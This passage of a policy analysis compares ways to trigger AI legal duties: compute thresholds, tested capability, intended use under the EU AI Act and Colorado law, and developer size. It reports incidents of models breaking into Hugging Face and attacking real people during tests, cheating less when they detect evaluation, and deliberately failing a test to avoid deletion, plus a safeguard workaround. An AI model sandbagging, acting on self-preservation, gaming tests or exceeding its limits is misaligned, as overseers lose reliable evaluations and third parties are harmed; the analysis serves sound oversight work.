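This is a good reply to the complaint that compute thresholds catch harmless models, but it does much less to address dangerous models below the threshold, which never reach the testing stage. The EU partly remedies this by letting the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk whatever its training compute, but the Commission must first notice the model. Caputo expected the 10^25 figure to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives officials with limited resources a definite cutoff.

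How serious this gap is depends on whether the law is meant to catch dangerous abilities when they first appear or wherever they exist. Transformer defends thresholds for catching new abilities, because these are likely to appear first in the models trained with the most compute. It expressly leaves aside the question of catching them wherever they exist. Legislators can't leave that question aside for long, because improving algorithms will let other developers match the models that broke into Hugging Face with less and less training compute.

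The usefulness of a compute filter also depends on what the law does with the models it selects. SB 53 uses compute to pick out companies like OpenAI, but the state said the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the law's threshold for reporting an incident (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In November, California's government proposed a stronger second stage that includes baseline standards for all AI companies and independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

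## Triggering duties by tested capability

Training compute is a proxy for a model's capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out. A law can remove the first proxy by imposing duties when tests show that a model can do something dangerous. It could then cover a small model that is very good at hacking and leave out a larger one that isn't. But someone has to run the tests, and the results depend heavily on how they do it.

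### From an ability to a duty

A law that triggers duties by capability must first specify which capabilities count. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. It covered models even if their developers had added safeguards, which is sensible because safeguards can fail. However, the order's reporting duties were to depend on compute until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions.

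The next step is to choose a test. Multiple-choice questions about viruses are inexpensive, but answering them is very different from making a virus. A trial in which novices attempt laboratory work with and without the model's help is much more realistic, but it is slow and expensive. Hacking is easier to test because testers can check whether an attack worked.

The law then needs a threshold score. Suppose it covers any model that solves at least 80% of 200 hacking tasks. A model that solves exactly 80% of such tasks on average would usually score between about 74% and 86% by chance. A developer that could repeat the test and report the lowest score might avoid the duties without changing the model.

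The threshold can also stay fixed or move with the technology. An early version of California's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The second test was meant to catch capable models that used little compute, and it would have covered more models each year as developers found ways to reach the same performance with less. After critics complained that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced that test with an exemption for models that cost $100 million or less to train, even those above the compute threshold.

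The law has to specify who runs the tests, when they run them, and what duties follow from the results. A developer whose model scores high might have to notify a regulator, add safeguards or postpone the release.

### Designation in the EU

The EU AI Act already lets capability trigger legal duties. The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, such as DeepSeek-V3, as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

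Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for the Commission's decision. Only one is mainly about tested ability. It covers benchmark results, how well the model adapts to new tasks, its autonomy and the tools it can use, but the Act sets no score that would decide the matter. The other criteria are the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, the types of input and output, the model's reach among businesses, and its number of registered users. The Act presumes a large reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

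The standard behind these criteria is relative. A model has "high-impact capabilities" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. Read literally, this means that a model as good at hacking as the best models of 2025 could fall short of the standard in 2027, even though it could still break into a hospital's computers just as well. A fixed threshold for each dangerous ability would avoid this, but it would cover more and more models as the ability spread.

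Once a model counts as posing systemic risk, its provider can follow the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how to comply with the Act. The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that the Act contains relatively little about malicious misuse of agents, while the Code requires extensive precautions.

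For each risk, the provider defines tiers by what a model can do, tests which tier its model has reached, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the provider must add safeguards or withhold the model. These duties therefore depend on tested capability, even though the regime usually uses compute to determine which models it covers. But each provider sets its own tiers, so two companies could test equally dangerous models and reach different conclusions. Providers have to publish only summaries of their frameworks, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks.

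### Anthropic's own thresholds

Some developers adopted such triggers before any law required them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards once a model has particular abilities. One threshold has been whether a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or obtain, and then use, weapons capable of mass casualties. If a model reached that threshold, Anthropic had to filter requests for such help and better protect the model's weights from theft.

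In May 2025 the company applied these measures to Claude Opus 4 because its tests could no longer rule out, as they had for earlier models, that the model had crossed the threshold. The company had not established that it had.

Anthropic still runs such tests. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the documentation for the company's November models, which includes evaluations of biological threats and autonomy under the policy, a METR report on capabilities, and a separate chapter on hacking. Because a company can rewrite its own policy, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for federal legislation by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would keep developers' thresholds but have a regulator set minimum standards for them.

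### The American order of June 2026

The US government adopted a capability trigger on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, gave security agencies and the Treasury 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well models hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies, and may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14.

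All of this is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, considers the framework a workable basis for regulation but argues that the government should have made it mandatory.

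The timing also leaves a gap, because the 30 days count back from a planned release. They would never have started for the unreleased OpenAI prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

### Two models withdrawn

Ten days after the order, the government went much further with a separate directive. On 12 June, it told Anthropic to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals anywhere, including its own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known American use of export controls in this way.

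Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter did not explain the government's concern in any detail. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards that keep Fable from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic describes the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The demonstration the company saw turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which it says other public models could find without a workaround. The government has not published its own account.

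Both models returned on 1 July, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that the government had relaxed the controls (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic had added a new filter, which flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

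If Anthropic's account is right, the trigger was a weakness in the model's safeguards, and the remedy was a better safeguard. No published score determined when the models had to be withdrawn or when they could return. A drafter could defend such a trigger because the public uses the model with its safeguards in place. But Anthropic objects that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so the same standard would halt nearly all new releases. It says it would accept a government power to block unsafe models if a statute set out a transparent process based on technical facts.

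ARI proposes a limited version of such a power. Named senior officials could stop the release or use of a model at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. By contrast, Anthropic's models were unavailable for almost three weeks over evidence that the company says it received only verbally.

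### Is this licensing?

OpenAI was the next company affected. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request and after showing officials what the model could do. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, technology policy chief at the Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. Under it, the government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but worries that an administration could use the same power to punish critics or favour a company it likes.

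The left-leaning Center for American Progress shares this view with the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, whose post *What Should Be Done* (26 June 2026) argues that the order was a disguised preapproval regime.

An analysis in Just Security had pointed out that the administration could not lawfully require licences without an existing statutory power or a new law. Export controls gave it such a power, at least over access by foreigners. But OpenAI agreed to a request, and no rule obliges the next developer to do the same. The comparison with licensing fairly describes how the largest companies now behave, but a licence applicant would normally know the standard and could appeal.

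The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and who is allowed to read it. An agency has good reason to keep the questions in a hacking test secret, because developers could otherwise train on them. That doesn't justify hiding the passing threshold, which the agency could describe without revealing any questions.

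| Scheme | What counts | Is the passing line public? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU designation | Ability, along with size and reach | The criteria are public, but the Act sets no score | Systemic-risk duties |
| EU Code of Practice | The four named risks and any others the provider identifies | Each provider sets its own and may publish only a summary | More safeguards, or no release |
| Anthropic's policy | Abilities such as helping novices make weapons | Yes, in words, but the company can change it | Stronger safeguards and security |
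| Order 14409 | Hacking ability | No, the process is classified | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days |
| Directive of 12 June | Apparently, a way around safeguards | No | Suspension of both models |

### What a test can miss

A test can prove that a model has an ability, but a failed test doesn't prove that the model lacks it, because the testers may have given it too little time or the wrong tools. For example, a model asked to write an attack on a program in a single answer may fail because of one wrong number. The same model can complete the attack as an agent, with software that lets it run the program, read the error message, correct the number and try again.

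The result of a capability test also depends on how many attempts the model gets. If a model succeeds on average once in twenty independent tries, it has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries and a 99% chance in a hundred. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes. But a criminal can run an agent all weekend, so a test that stops after three attempts may seriously underestimate the danger.

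To address this, the Code of Practice calls for providers to test a model with the skill and tools a realistic attacker would have, and in the kinds of system customers may build with it. That is the right standard for agents, but a provider can't foresee every tool. An integrator might add a database of software flaws a year after the test. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that changes to a model or its surrounding software can make a finding misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that each finding state the conditions under which it holds, and expire when those conditions change. A legal trigger based on tests would need the same rule, because otherwise an old result would exempt a much more capable agent from the duties.

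Tests also come late, because a developer can't fully test a model until it has been trained. By the time the developer has the results, its staff may already be using the model, and someone may have stolen it.

Testing can itself do harm, as it did to Hugging Face. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. AISI had given its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute then paused its riskiest hacking tests until it had restricted that access and begun monitoring tests as they ran. A duty triggered only by a bad test result would come too late for such cases, so the duty to test safely needs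 an earlier trigger, such as compute.

### When a model recognises the test

Models increasingly detect when they are being tested. UK AISI found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Alignment evaluations examine how a model chooses to behave, such as whether it will break a rule to finish a task, while capability tests examine what it can do when it tries.

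Models' ability to recognise tests is a serious problem for tests of behaviour, because a model may behave better when it believes it is being watched. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark. The same statement made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This was a quick experiment on one task, and its author calls it very tentative. But Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, has seen a similar effect. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding it reduced that behaviour.

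In 43% of transcripts, Anthropic's own audit found signs inside Mythos 5.2 that awareness of a test had shaped a choice. The 96% figure does not mean that the model behaved differently in 96% of cases. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that even the 43% figure doesn't show how much the behaviour changed or in which direction.

Tests of ability are less vulnerable, because recognising a test doesn't enable a model to break into a server that is beyond its skill. A high score therefore remains good evidence. A low score is weaker evidence, because a model that recognises the test could fail on purpose. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, though nobody had told it to preserve itself. Given the 96% figure, a regulator should check a low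 score before accepting it, for example by briefly training the model on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps, although the figure isn't evidence that Mythos 5.2 deliberately failed a test.

Bad behaviour also remains informative when a model suspects a test. In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model frequently attacked even when it would acknowledge, if asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence whether or not the model believes the setting is real.

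### The incentive not to look

Developers have their own reasons to prefer a low score. Suppose two companies train similar models. One spends two months testing and finds that its model can break into corporate networks, so it has to notify the regulator, delay the release and pay for safeguards. The other gives its model a short quiz, finds nothing and starts selling. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that capability triggers reward the second company. A test that gave the model few attempts and no tools would look respectable but find very little.

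One reply is to make thorough testing compulsory and use a different trigger to decide who must do it. ARI would cover developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The government would test their models and also inspect the companies, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. It could learn from testing that a model had crossed a threshold and the developer had done nothing, and from inspection that the developer had never run the test. ARI also wants the regulator to eventually adopt a definition based on capability. If that definition replaced the compute threshold altogether, developers would again have an incentive not to look for dangers, because no one could require them to test until they had found one.

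A government can also lack the staff to do this. ARI doubts that public examiners could keep up as the number of developers grows, and would eventually let accredited private firms share the work. Brundage and colleagues favour such outside auditors, but warn that developers currently have a lot of influence over when outsiders test, what they examine and what they publish. To stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, they propose standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before people move between developers and auditors. They also want other ways of paying auditors, so that the developer being audited isn't the customer. Even with these measures, they think auditors can't yet feasibly rule out serious deception by a developer.

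How a government responds to bad news affects how much it is told. Anthropic says it worked with US officials to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but still had to withdraw the model the week it launched.

Companies that expect such treatment may show officials less. But OpenAI showed them more and accepted a limited release, perhaps because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. A smaller developer with no relationship to the government might well choose differently.

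Safety margins deal with the incentive more directly. A law can set the passing line well below the dangerous level, to allow for chance, weak tests and tools added later. It can also impose the duties unless the developer shows that its model lacks the ability, as Anthropic did for itself with Claude Opus 4. A company then gains nothing by not testing, because the duties apply until it produces good evidence. This would be a heavy burden on everyone who trains a model, including the eight-person security firm, so it suits companies that some other trigger has already selected. Those companies would still want to choose easy tests, so the regulator would have to set the standard of proof.

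## Triggering duties by intended use

Nobody can tell from a model's score on a hacking test how it will treat a job applicant. The firm that told its office agent to rank 200 applications could have harmed the women with career gaps just as badly using a much weaker model, because the harm came from the task. Laws based on use therefore list tasks in which an error or a prejudice can deprive somebody of a job, a loan or a school place, and impose duties on those who build or use AI for these tasks.

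The EU AI Act has the most detailed list of uses that trigger legal duties, and Colorado has a shorter one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Such a list suits a product with one stated purpose. It suits a general-purpose agent less well, because the agent's maker can name many purposes or none.

### How the AI Act decides that a system is high-risk

Article 6 of the Act sets out two routes into the high-risk category. The product route covers AI that is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, under one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, but only if the product must also be assessed by an outside body. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, gives cars, toys and aviation as examples. Few general-purpose agents are likely to qualify this way, since a manufacturer would have to build one into a product and rely on it for safety.

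The other route is Annex III, which covers only specific uses within eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. In employment, these uses include filtering applications, evaluating candidates and monitoring workers' performance. In essential services, they include judging whether a person qualifies for public benefits or is creditworthy, but software that judges only companies' finances is not covered. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses that meet conditions in the Act.

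A provider can exempt a system on the list under Article 6(3) if one of four conditions holds. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrates each of them:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting visa papers into fixed folders without marking any of them as more useful than others.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by flagging contradictions in a completed report.
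- It looks for patterns in past decisions, such as oddities in a teacher's grading, and does not replace or influence the earlier judgment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by giving a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions without analysing the claimant's case.

None of these exemptions applies if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their health, reliability or performance at work. Most tools that score or rank applicants therefore do not qualify for an exemption.

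The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies for an exemption. It must write down its reasons before release and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can check the classification, order corrections, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

When a system is classed as high-risk, its provider must set up risk and quality management, control the quality of its training data, keep detailed technical documentation, give deployers instructions, register the system and monitor it after release. People must also be able to oversee the system. Certain deployers must assess its effects on fundamental rights before using it. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has drafted a template for that assessment and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027.

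This summer's amendments postponed the rules for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and the rules for the product route from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

### A product for every purpose

A system's intended purpose depends largely on how its provider describes it. A company that sells an agent for "any office task" could therefore argue that it intends no particular use, and so none of the uses in Annex III. If that argument succeeded, the most versatile products would escape the high-risk rules.

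The Commission rejected that reading in the draft guidelines it published on 19 May 2026. Under the draft, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. This holds especially where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

If a provider's advertising or examples promote a high-risk use, a disclaimer elsewhere, such as in the terms of service, does not remove that use from the system's intended purpose. The European Commission wants any limits to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials, including its contracts, instructions and technical documentation.

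The Act also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition lies outside the intended purpose. A provider is not selling a hiring tool merely because it can guess that some customers will use its product for hiring. This is hard to reconcile with the rule on general-purpose systems, where foreseeability helps to bring a use within the intended purpose. The two are consistent only if the provider's description determines which one applies. A customer who ranks job applicants is then misusing the product if the provider has credibly excluded recruitment, but using it as intended if the provider has excluded nothing.

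Human involvement doesn't by itself change the classification. A tool that ranks applicants remains high-risk even if a manager makes every final decision, because the tool's purpose is the same. Human oversight is one of the duties that follow from high-risk status, so a provider could hardly use it to escape that status. What people do can help show that the system's own task is merely procedural or preparatory, but requiring somebody to click "approve" is not enough to obtain an exemption.

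Providers cannot avoid the rules by dividing the work among several agents. Suppose one agent extracts facts from CVs, a second compares them with the job description and a third drafts the refusals. If their joint output materially influences who gets an interview, the Commission would treat all three as a single high-risk system, even though the first might qualify for an exemption on its own. A separate component that contributes nothing to the decision is not part of that system.

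That rule works best when one company designed the combination. But a manager may connect agents from three vendors, none of which planned for its agent to work with the others. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on who is responsible along such a chain.

Timing is harder to fix because a provider has to classify its system before putting it on the market, when an agent has no task yet. The customer may supply the task in one sentence a year later, after connecting tools that the provider has never seen. The draft therefore makes the provider responsible for every use it has not ruled out, which is simple to apply but very broad.

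The guidelines will not be binding even when final. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a software vendor's guide, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. No final version appeared to be public by early December, so the rule on general-purpose systems could still change.

### An office assistant, sold two ways

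A hypothetical company sells an office assistant to small businesses. Its website promises help with "everything your office does", and a video shows the assistant handling invoices, travel and CVs. The company's terms forbid any use that the AI Act classifies as high-risk. Under the draft, the assistant is still high-risk, because the video promotes using it to handle CVs, which the terms forbid. Cutting the CVs from the video would remove the contradiction, but the company would still be advertising the assistant for everything an office does and relying on a clause that few customers read.

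A competitor sells an assistant built on the same model. Its website, contracts, instructions and technical documentation all describe a tool for invoices, letters and calendars, and all prohibit customers from using it to select or evaluate job applicants. The company's sales staff don't offer it to recruiters. The exclusion is credible, so recruitment is not part of the intended purpose. To avoid high-risk status altogether, the company would have to exclude the other Annex III uses, such as judging a person's creditworthiness, just as carefully.

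If the firm with a dozen employees buys the second assistant and ranks its 200 applicants anyway, the women with career gaps are no better off than with the first, but different parties have duties. The first company should have tested and documented its product for hiring, while the second had no such duty. The firm may have taken on a provider's duties itself by changing the assistant's intended use.

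The Commission's general principles concern how a provider describes its product and do not expressly require the software to refuse a forbidden task. A careful provider would probably also build in a refusal, since a market authority might doubt an exclusion if the assistant performs the excluded task whenever a customer asks. A built-in refusal would also help applicants more than any contract wording.

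A provider could also exclude only part of recruitment. The draft contains many examples of tools that each perform a single task, and some of the distinctions between them are subtle.

| Task | Status under the draft |
|---|---|
| Organise the information in CVs into a searchable database | Exempt |
| Schedule interviews and send reminders | Exempt |
| Check a lawyer's bar membership against the official register | Exempt |
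| Write a job description from a recruiter's own list of tasks and qualifications | Exempt |
| Decide which qualifications the job requires, then write the description | High-risk |
| Search social media for candidates and draw up a shortlist | High-risk |
| Score or rank applicants | High-risk |
| Run background checks that flag risks such as unexplained employment gaps | High-risk, with no exemption because it involves profiling |
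| Help a jobseeker adapt her own CV to a vacancy | Not a listed use |

An agent could do all the tasks in the table in one afternoon, and a user could move from an exempt task to a high-risk one by adding "and tell me who looks best" to the request. The exemptions were easier to apply when each task was done by a separate product.

### Texas and Colorado

American states have tried similar lists with varying success. Texas's HB 1709 would have required developers and larger corporate users to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but it never passed. The state instead enacted HB 149, in force since 1 January 2026, which bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Unequal results are not enough to prove that intent. The manager who ranked 200 applicants did not mean to exclude mothers, so HB 149 would probably not help those mothers. Under HB 1709,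 the outcome would have depended on the employer's size.

Colorado passed a broad law, SB 24-205, in 2024, but it never took effect. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* explains that businesses objected to the law's wide risk-management duties and impact assessments. According to StateScoop, legislators had already moved its start from February to June 2026 when xAI sued the state on 9 April. The company argued, among other things, that the law would force developers to rework their models' outputs to fit the state's views (Squire Patton Boggs, *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall*, 2026).

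The Justice Department moved to join the suit, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups while permitting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. On 27 April a magistrate judge paused enforcement at the parties' joint request. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, in May.

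The new law keeps the trigger but lightens the duties. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarises the law as covering technology that processes personal data and produces output such as predictions, scores or rankings. Duties arise when that output "materially influences" a consequential decision about a person, in areas including employment, housing, lending, insurance, education, healthcare and essential government services. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome; clerical uses don't count.

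A company that uses such a tool must disclose this before the decision. If the decision goes against the person, the company must describe it in plain language, including the tool's role, and explain the person's rights. Crosman (2026) writes in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that for banks this includes showing customers the data behind a refused loan. People can have factual errors in their data corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores.

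These notices would have told the women that software had ranked them. The right to correct data would have helped them less, because their career gaps were real and the right does not cover the low scores based on those gaps. A human review, which the law also provides for, would have been more useful to them.

Colorado's trigger also depends less on the seller's description. For a firm that uses the tool, the trigger depends on what the firm does with the output, so an office agent comes under the law once it helps choose whom to interview. Intended use still matters for liability. According to the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, developers and deployers are responsible only in relation to a tool's intended use. If a tool leads to illegal discrimination, they share liability according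 to fault.

California's own rules start on the same day. They apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, which a firm with a dozen employees would probably not reach. They also apply only where software substantially replaces human judgment, so the tool would fall outside them if a manager understood the ranking, looked at the other relevant information and had the power to overrule the ranking. Zweifel-Keegan notes that Colorado's rules can cover a tool that merely assists a decision and have no exception for small organisations. In the EU, the tool would be high-risk whatever the manager's role.

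What counts as material influence in Colorado is still in dispute. The state's attorney general published interim draft rules on 6 October and told businesses that his office would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adapted. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) replied in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise is not binding. The Chamber wants the rules to presume material influence in fewer cases and to apply at least twelve months after final publication. It also complains that the state has not estimated the cost of compliance.

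### Millions of harmless uses

Cost is the main objection to regulating by use. Far more organisations use AI than train large models, and most of what they do with it is harmless. A compute threshold affects a few dozen developers, while a law on hiring tools can affect every employer that uses one, including those with no lawyer and nobody who understands the software.

General-purpose agents make this worse. Suppose 50,000 businesses buy the office assistant whose maker excluded no uses, and 1,000 of them use it to rank applicants. The Act classifies the whole system as high-risk, so the provider must meet the high-risk requirements even though 49,000 customers use the product only for invoices and letters. Read literally, the Act also makes those customers deployers of a high-risk system. The provider can avoid this by excluding recruitment, but businesses that wanted help with hiring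 may then switch to a less careful provider's product or secretly break the terms.

Colorado's approach largely avoids the problem for users, because the 49,000 would have no duties until they made a covered decision. But it has the opposite weakness, because a dozen people in a small office have to recognise that asking an assistant for a shortlist of applicants triggers legal duties. Many won't, and the applicants are badly placed to notice when they don't.

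A use trigger is well suited to preventing discrimination and wrongful refusals because these harms happen where somebody uses the system. A developer can and should test whether its model tends to mark down career gaps. But whether a particular ranking is unfair depends on the job, the applicants and the employer's criteria, which exist only once there is a vacancy. At that point there is also a specific applicant to protect, who can receive a notice, correct a mistake or ask a person to review the decision. A rule aimed only at the largest models would not protect that applicant if the employer used a small one.

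Recruitment also belongs on the list because, as the European Commission points out, it is the main way into the labour market and employers know much more than candidates about how they choose. The Commission's overview of the Act adds that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes unfair treatment hard to prove. Discrimination law already forbids the unfair result, but a rejected applicant needs some evidence to use it. Records and notices supply that evidence, and they cost an employer much less than a full risk-management system.

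These arguments justify a use trigger for decisions about people, but the list of uses is still incomplete. It omits, for example, an agent telling a mattress shop about a customer's surgery or agreeing to an illegal trade in onion futures. The Commission can add uses, but it has to identify them first, and an agent can produce a new one during a single task.

The list also does not cover harm that occurs before anyone uses a product, because the high-risk duties start when a provider puts a system on the market or into service. The research prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face had no customers, and no sales materials or instructions for use that would show an intended purpose. According to Uuk, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed. It could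 ask because the Act also regulates providers of general-purpose models, however their customers use the models.

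## Triggering duties by the size of the developer

The prototype that broke into Hugging Face had no customers and no intended purpose. Its developer, OpenAI, decided how to isolate the test and who would watch the alerts, and it failed to connect warnings that different teams had seen. A rule about the model's size or uses would not have fixed that failure. Some scholars and legislators therefore want to impose duties on large AI companies themselves, covering how they operate as well as what they build.

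### Risks that belong to the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan argued for this approach in July 2025, starting with dangers that no test of a model would reveal. A company might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and uses it to build powerful models. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might also quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such failures.

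Other dangers come from combinations of models. Suppose a developer has a very capable agent with no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that was trained on some unpublished data on the subject. Neither is especially alarming alone, but the agent could query the weaker model. A law triggered by each model's properties might cover only the agent, while a law that covers the company can require it to control who connects the two. Risk can also spread from one model to the next, for instance if a developer uses a model with harmful aims to train its successors or to monitor the company's security.

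Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that companies change more slowly than models. In September 2024, shortly before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that outperformed many leading models at mathematics and programming. It would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's compute threshold, even though OpenAI was one of the companies the bill was meant to cover.

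A company trigger also makes it less important to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune and combine their models and change the software around them, so a law that requires a report on each new model has to specify how much change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead require a company to disclose, at regular intervals, any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in anything it is training, storing or running. The company would also have to disclose risky decisions made between those reports. SB 53 requires a report for each new or "substantially modified" frontier model, and large developers must explain how they decide when a modification is substantial.

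Rules for users would not deal with these risks either. A bank that buys access to a model can hardly detect that the model learned during training to deceive people, and may itself be deceived.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks rather than drug makers because an AI system's risk can change after sale. A widely used system constantly faces new attacks, such as instructions hidden in a web page that make an agent reveal private information. One successful attack could affect many customers at once, much as one bank's failure can spread to others. The comparison is less helpful for remedies, because supervisors can make a bank hold capital, which absorbs losses from almost any cause, and AI regulation has no obvious equivalent.

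### A billion dollars a year

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a trigger that would cover companies spending more than an illustrative $1 billion a year on broadly trained models meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks. A company that spent the same amount on face recognition would not be covered. They suggest that a law could instead count spending on compute alone, or combine several tests. In 2025 they estimated that five to ten American firms were building the most advanced systems.

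A developer knows its budget before it trains a model, and a spending threshold avoids the question of whether to count the compute used to produce synthetic data. But the law would have to define how to count spending. Suppose a developer buys $2 billion of chips that it will use for four years. If the law counts the full price in the year of purchase, the developer crosses the threshold that year and may fall below it the next. If the law spreads the cost over four years, the chips add $500 million a year and may never push the developer over the threshold. The law also has to specify whether to count free computing time from an investor.

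The choice between a spending trigger and a compute threshold matters most for mid-sized developers. SB 1047 paired 10^26 operations with a training cost of $100 million. If that is roughly what such a run costs, a company with a budget of $1 billion could afford ten. A developer that trained one such model and spent $300 million in total would fall below the spending trigger but meet a compute threshold. A company could also spend $1 billion on many smaller models and stay below the compute threshold. Probably few leading developers do this, since the largest models now take about 10^27 operations.

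Legislators can also select companies based on the models those companies develop, and then regulate each company as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this a sensible intermediate step, and three American states have adopted this approach.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Duties can therefore begin before a model is finished, and some apply even if the developer never releases it. A "large" frontier developer must also, together with its affiliates, have had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

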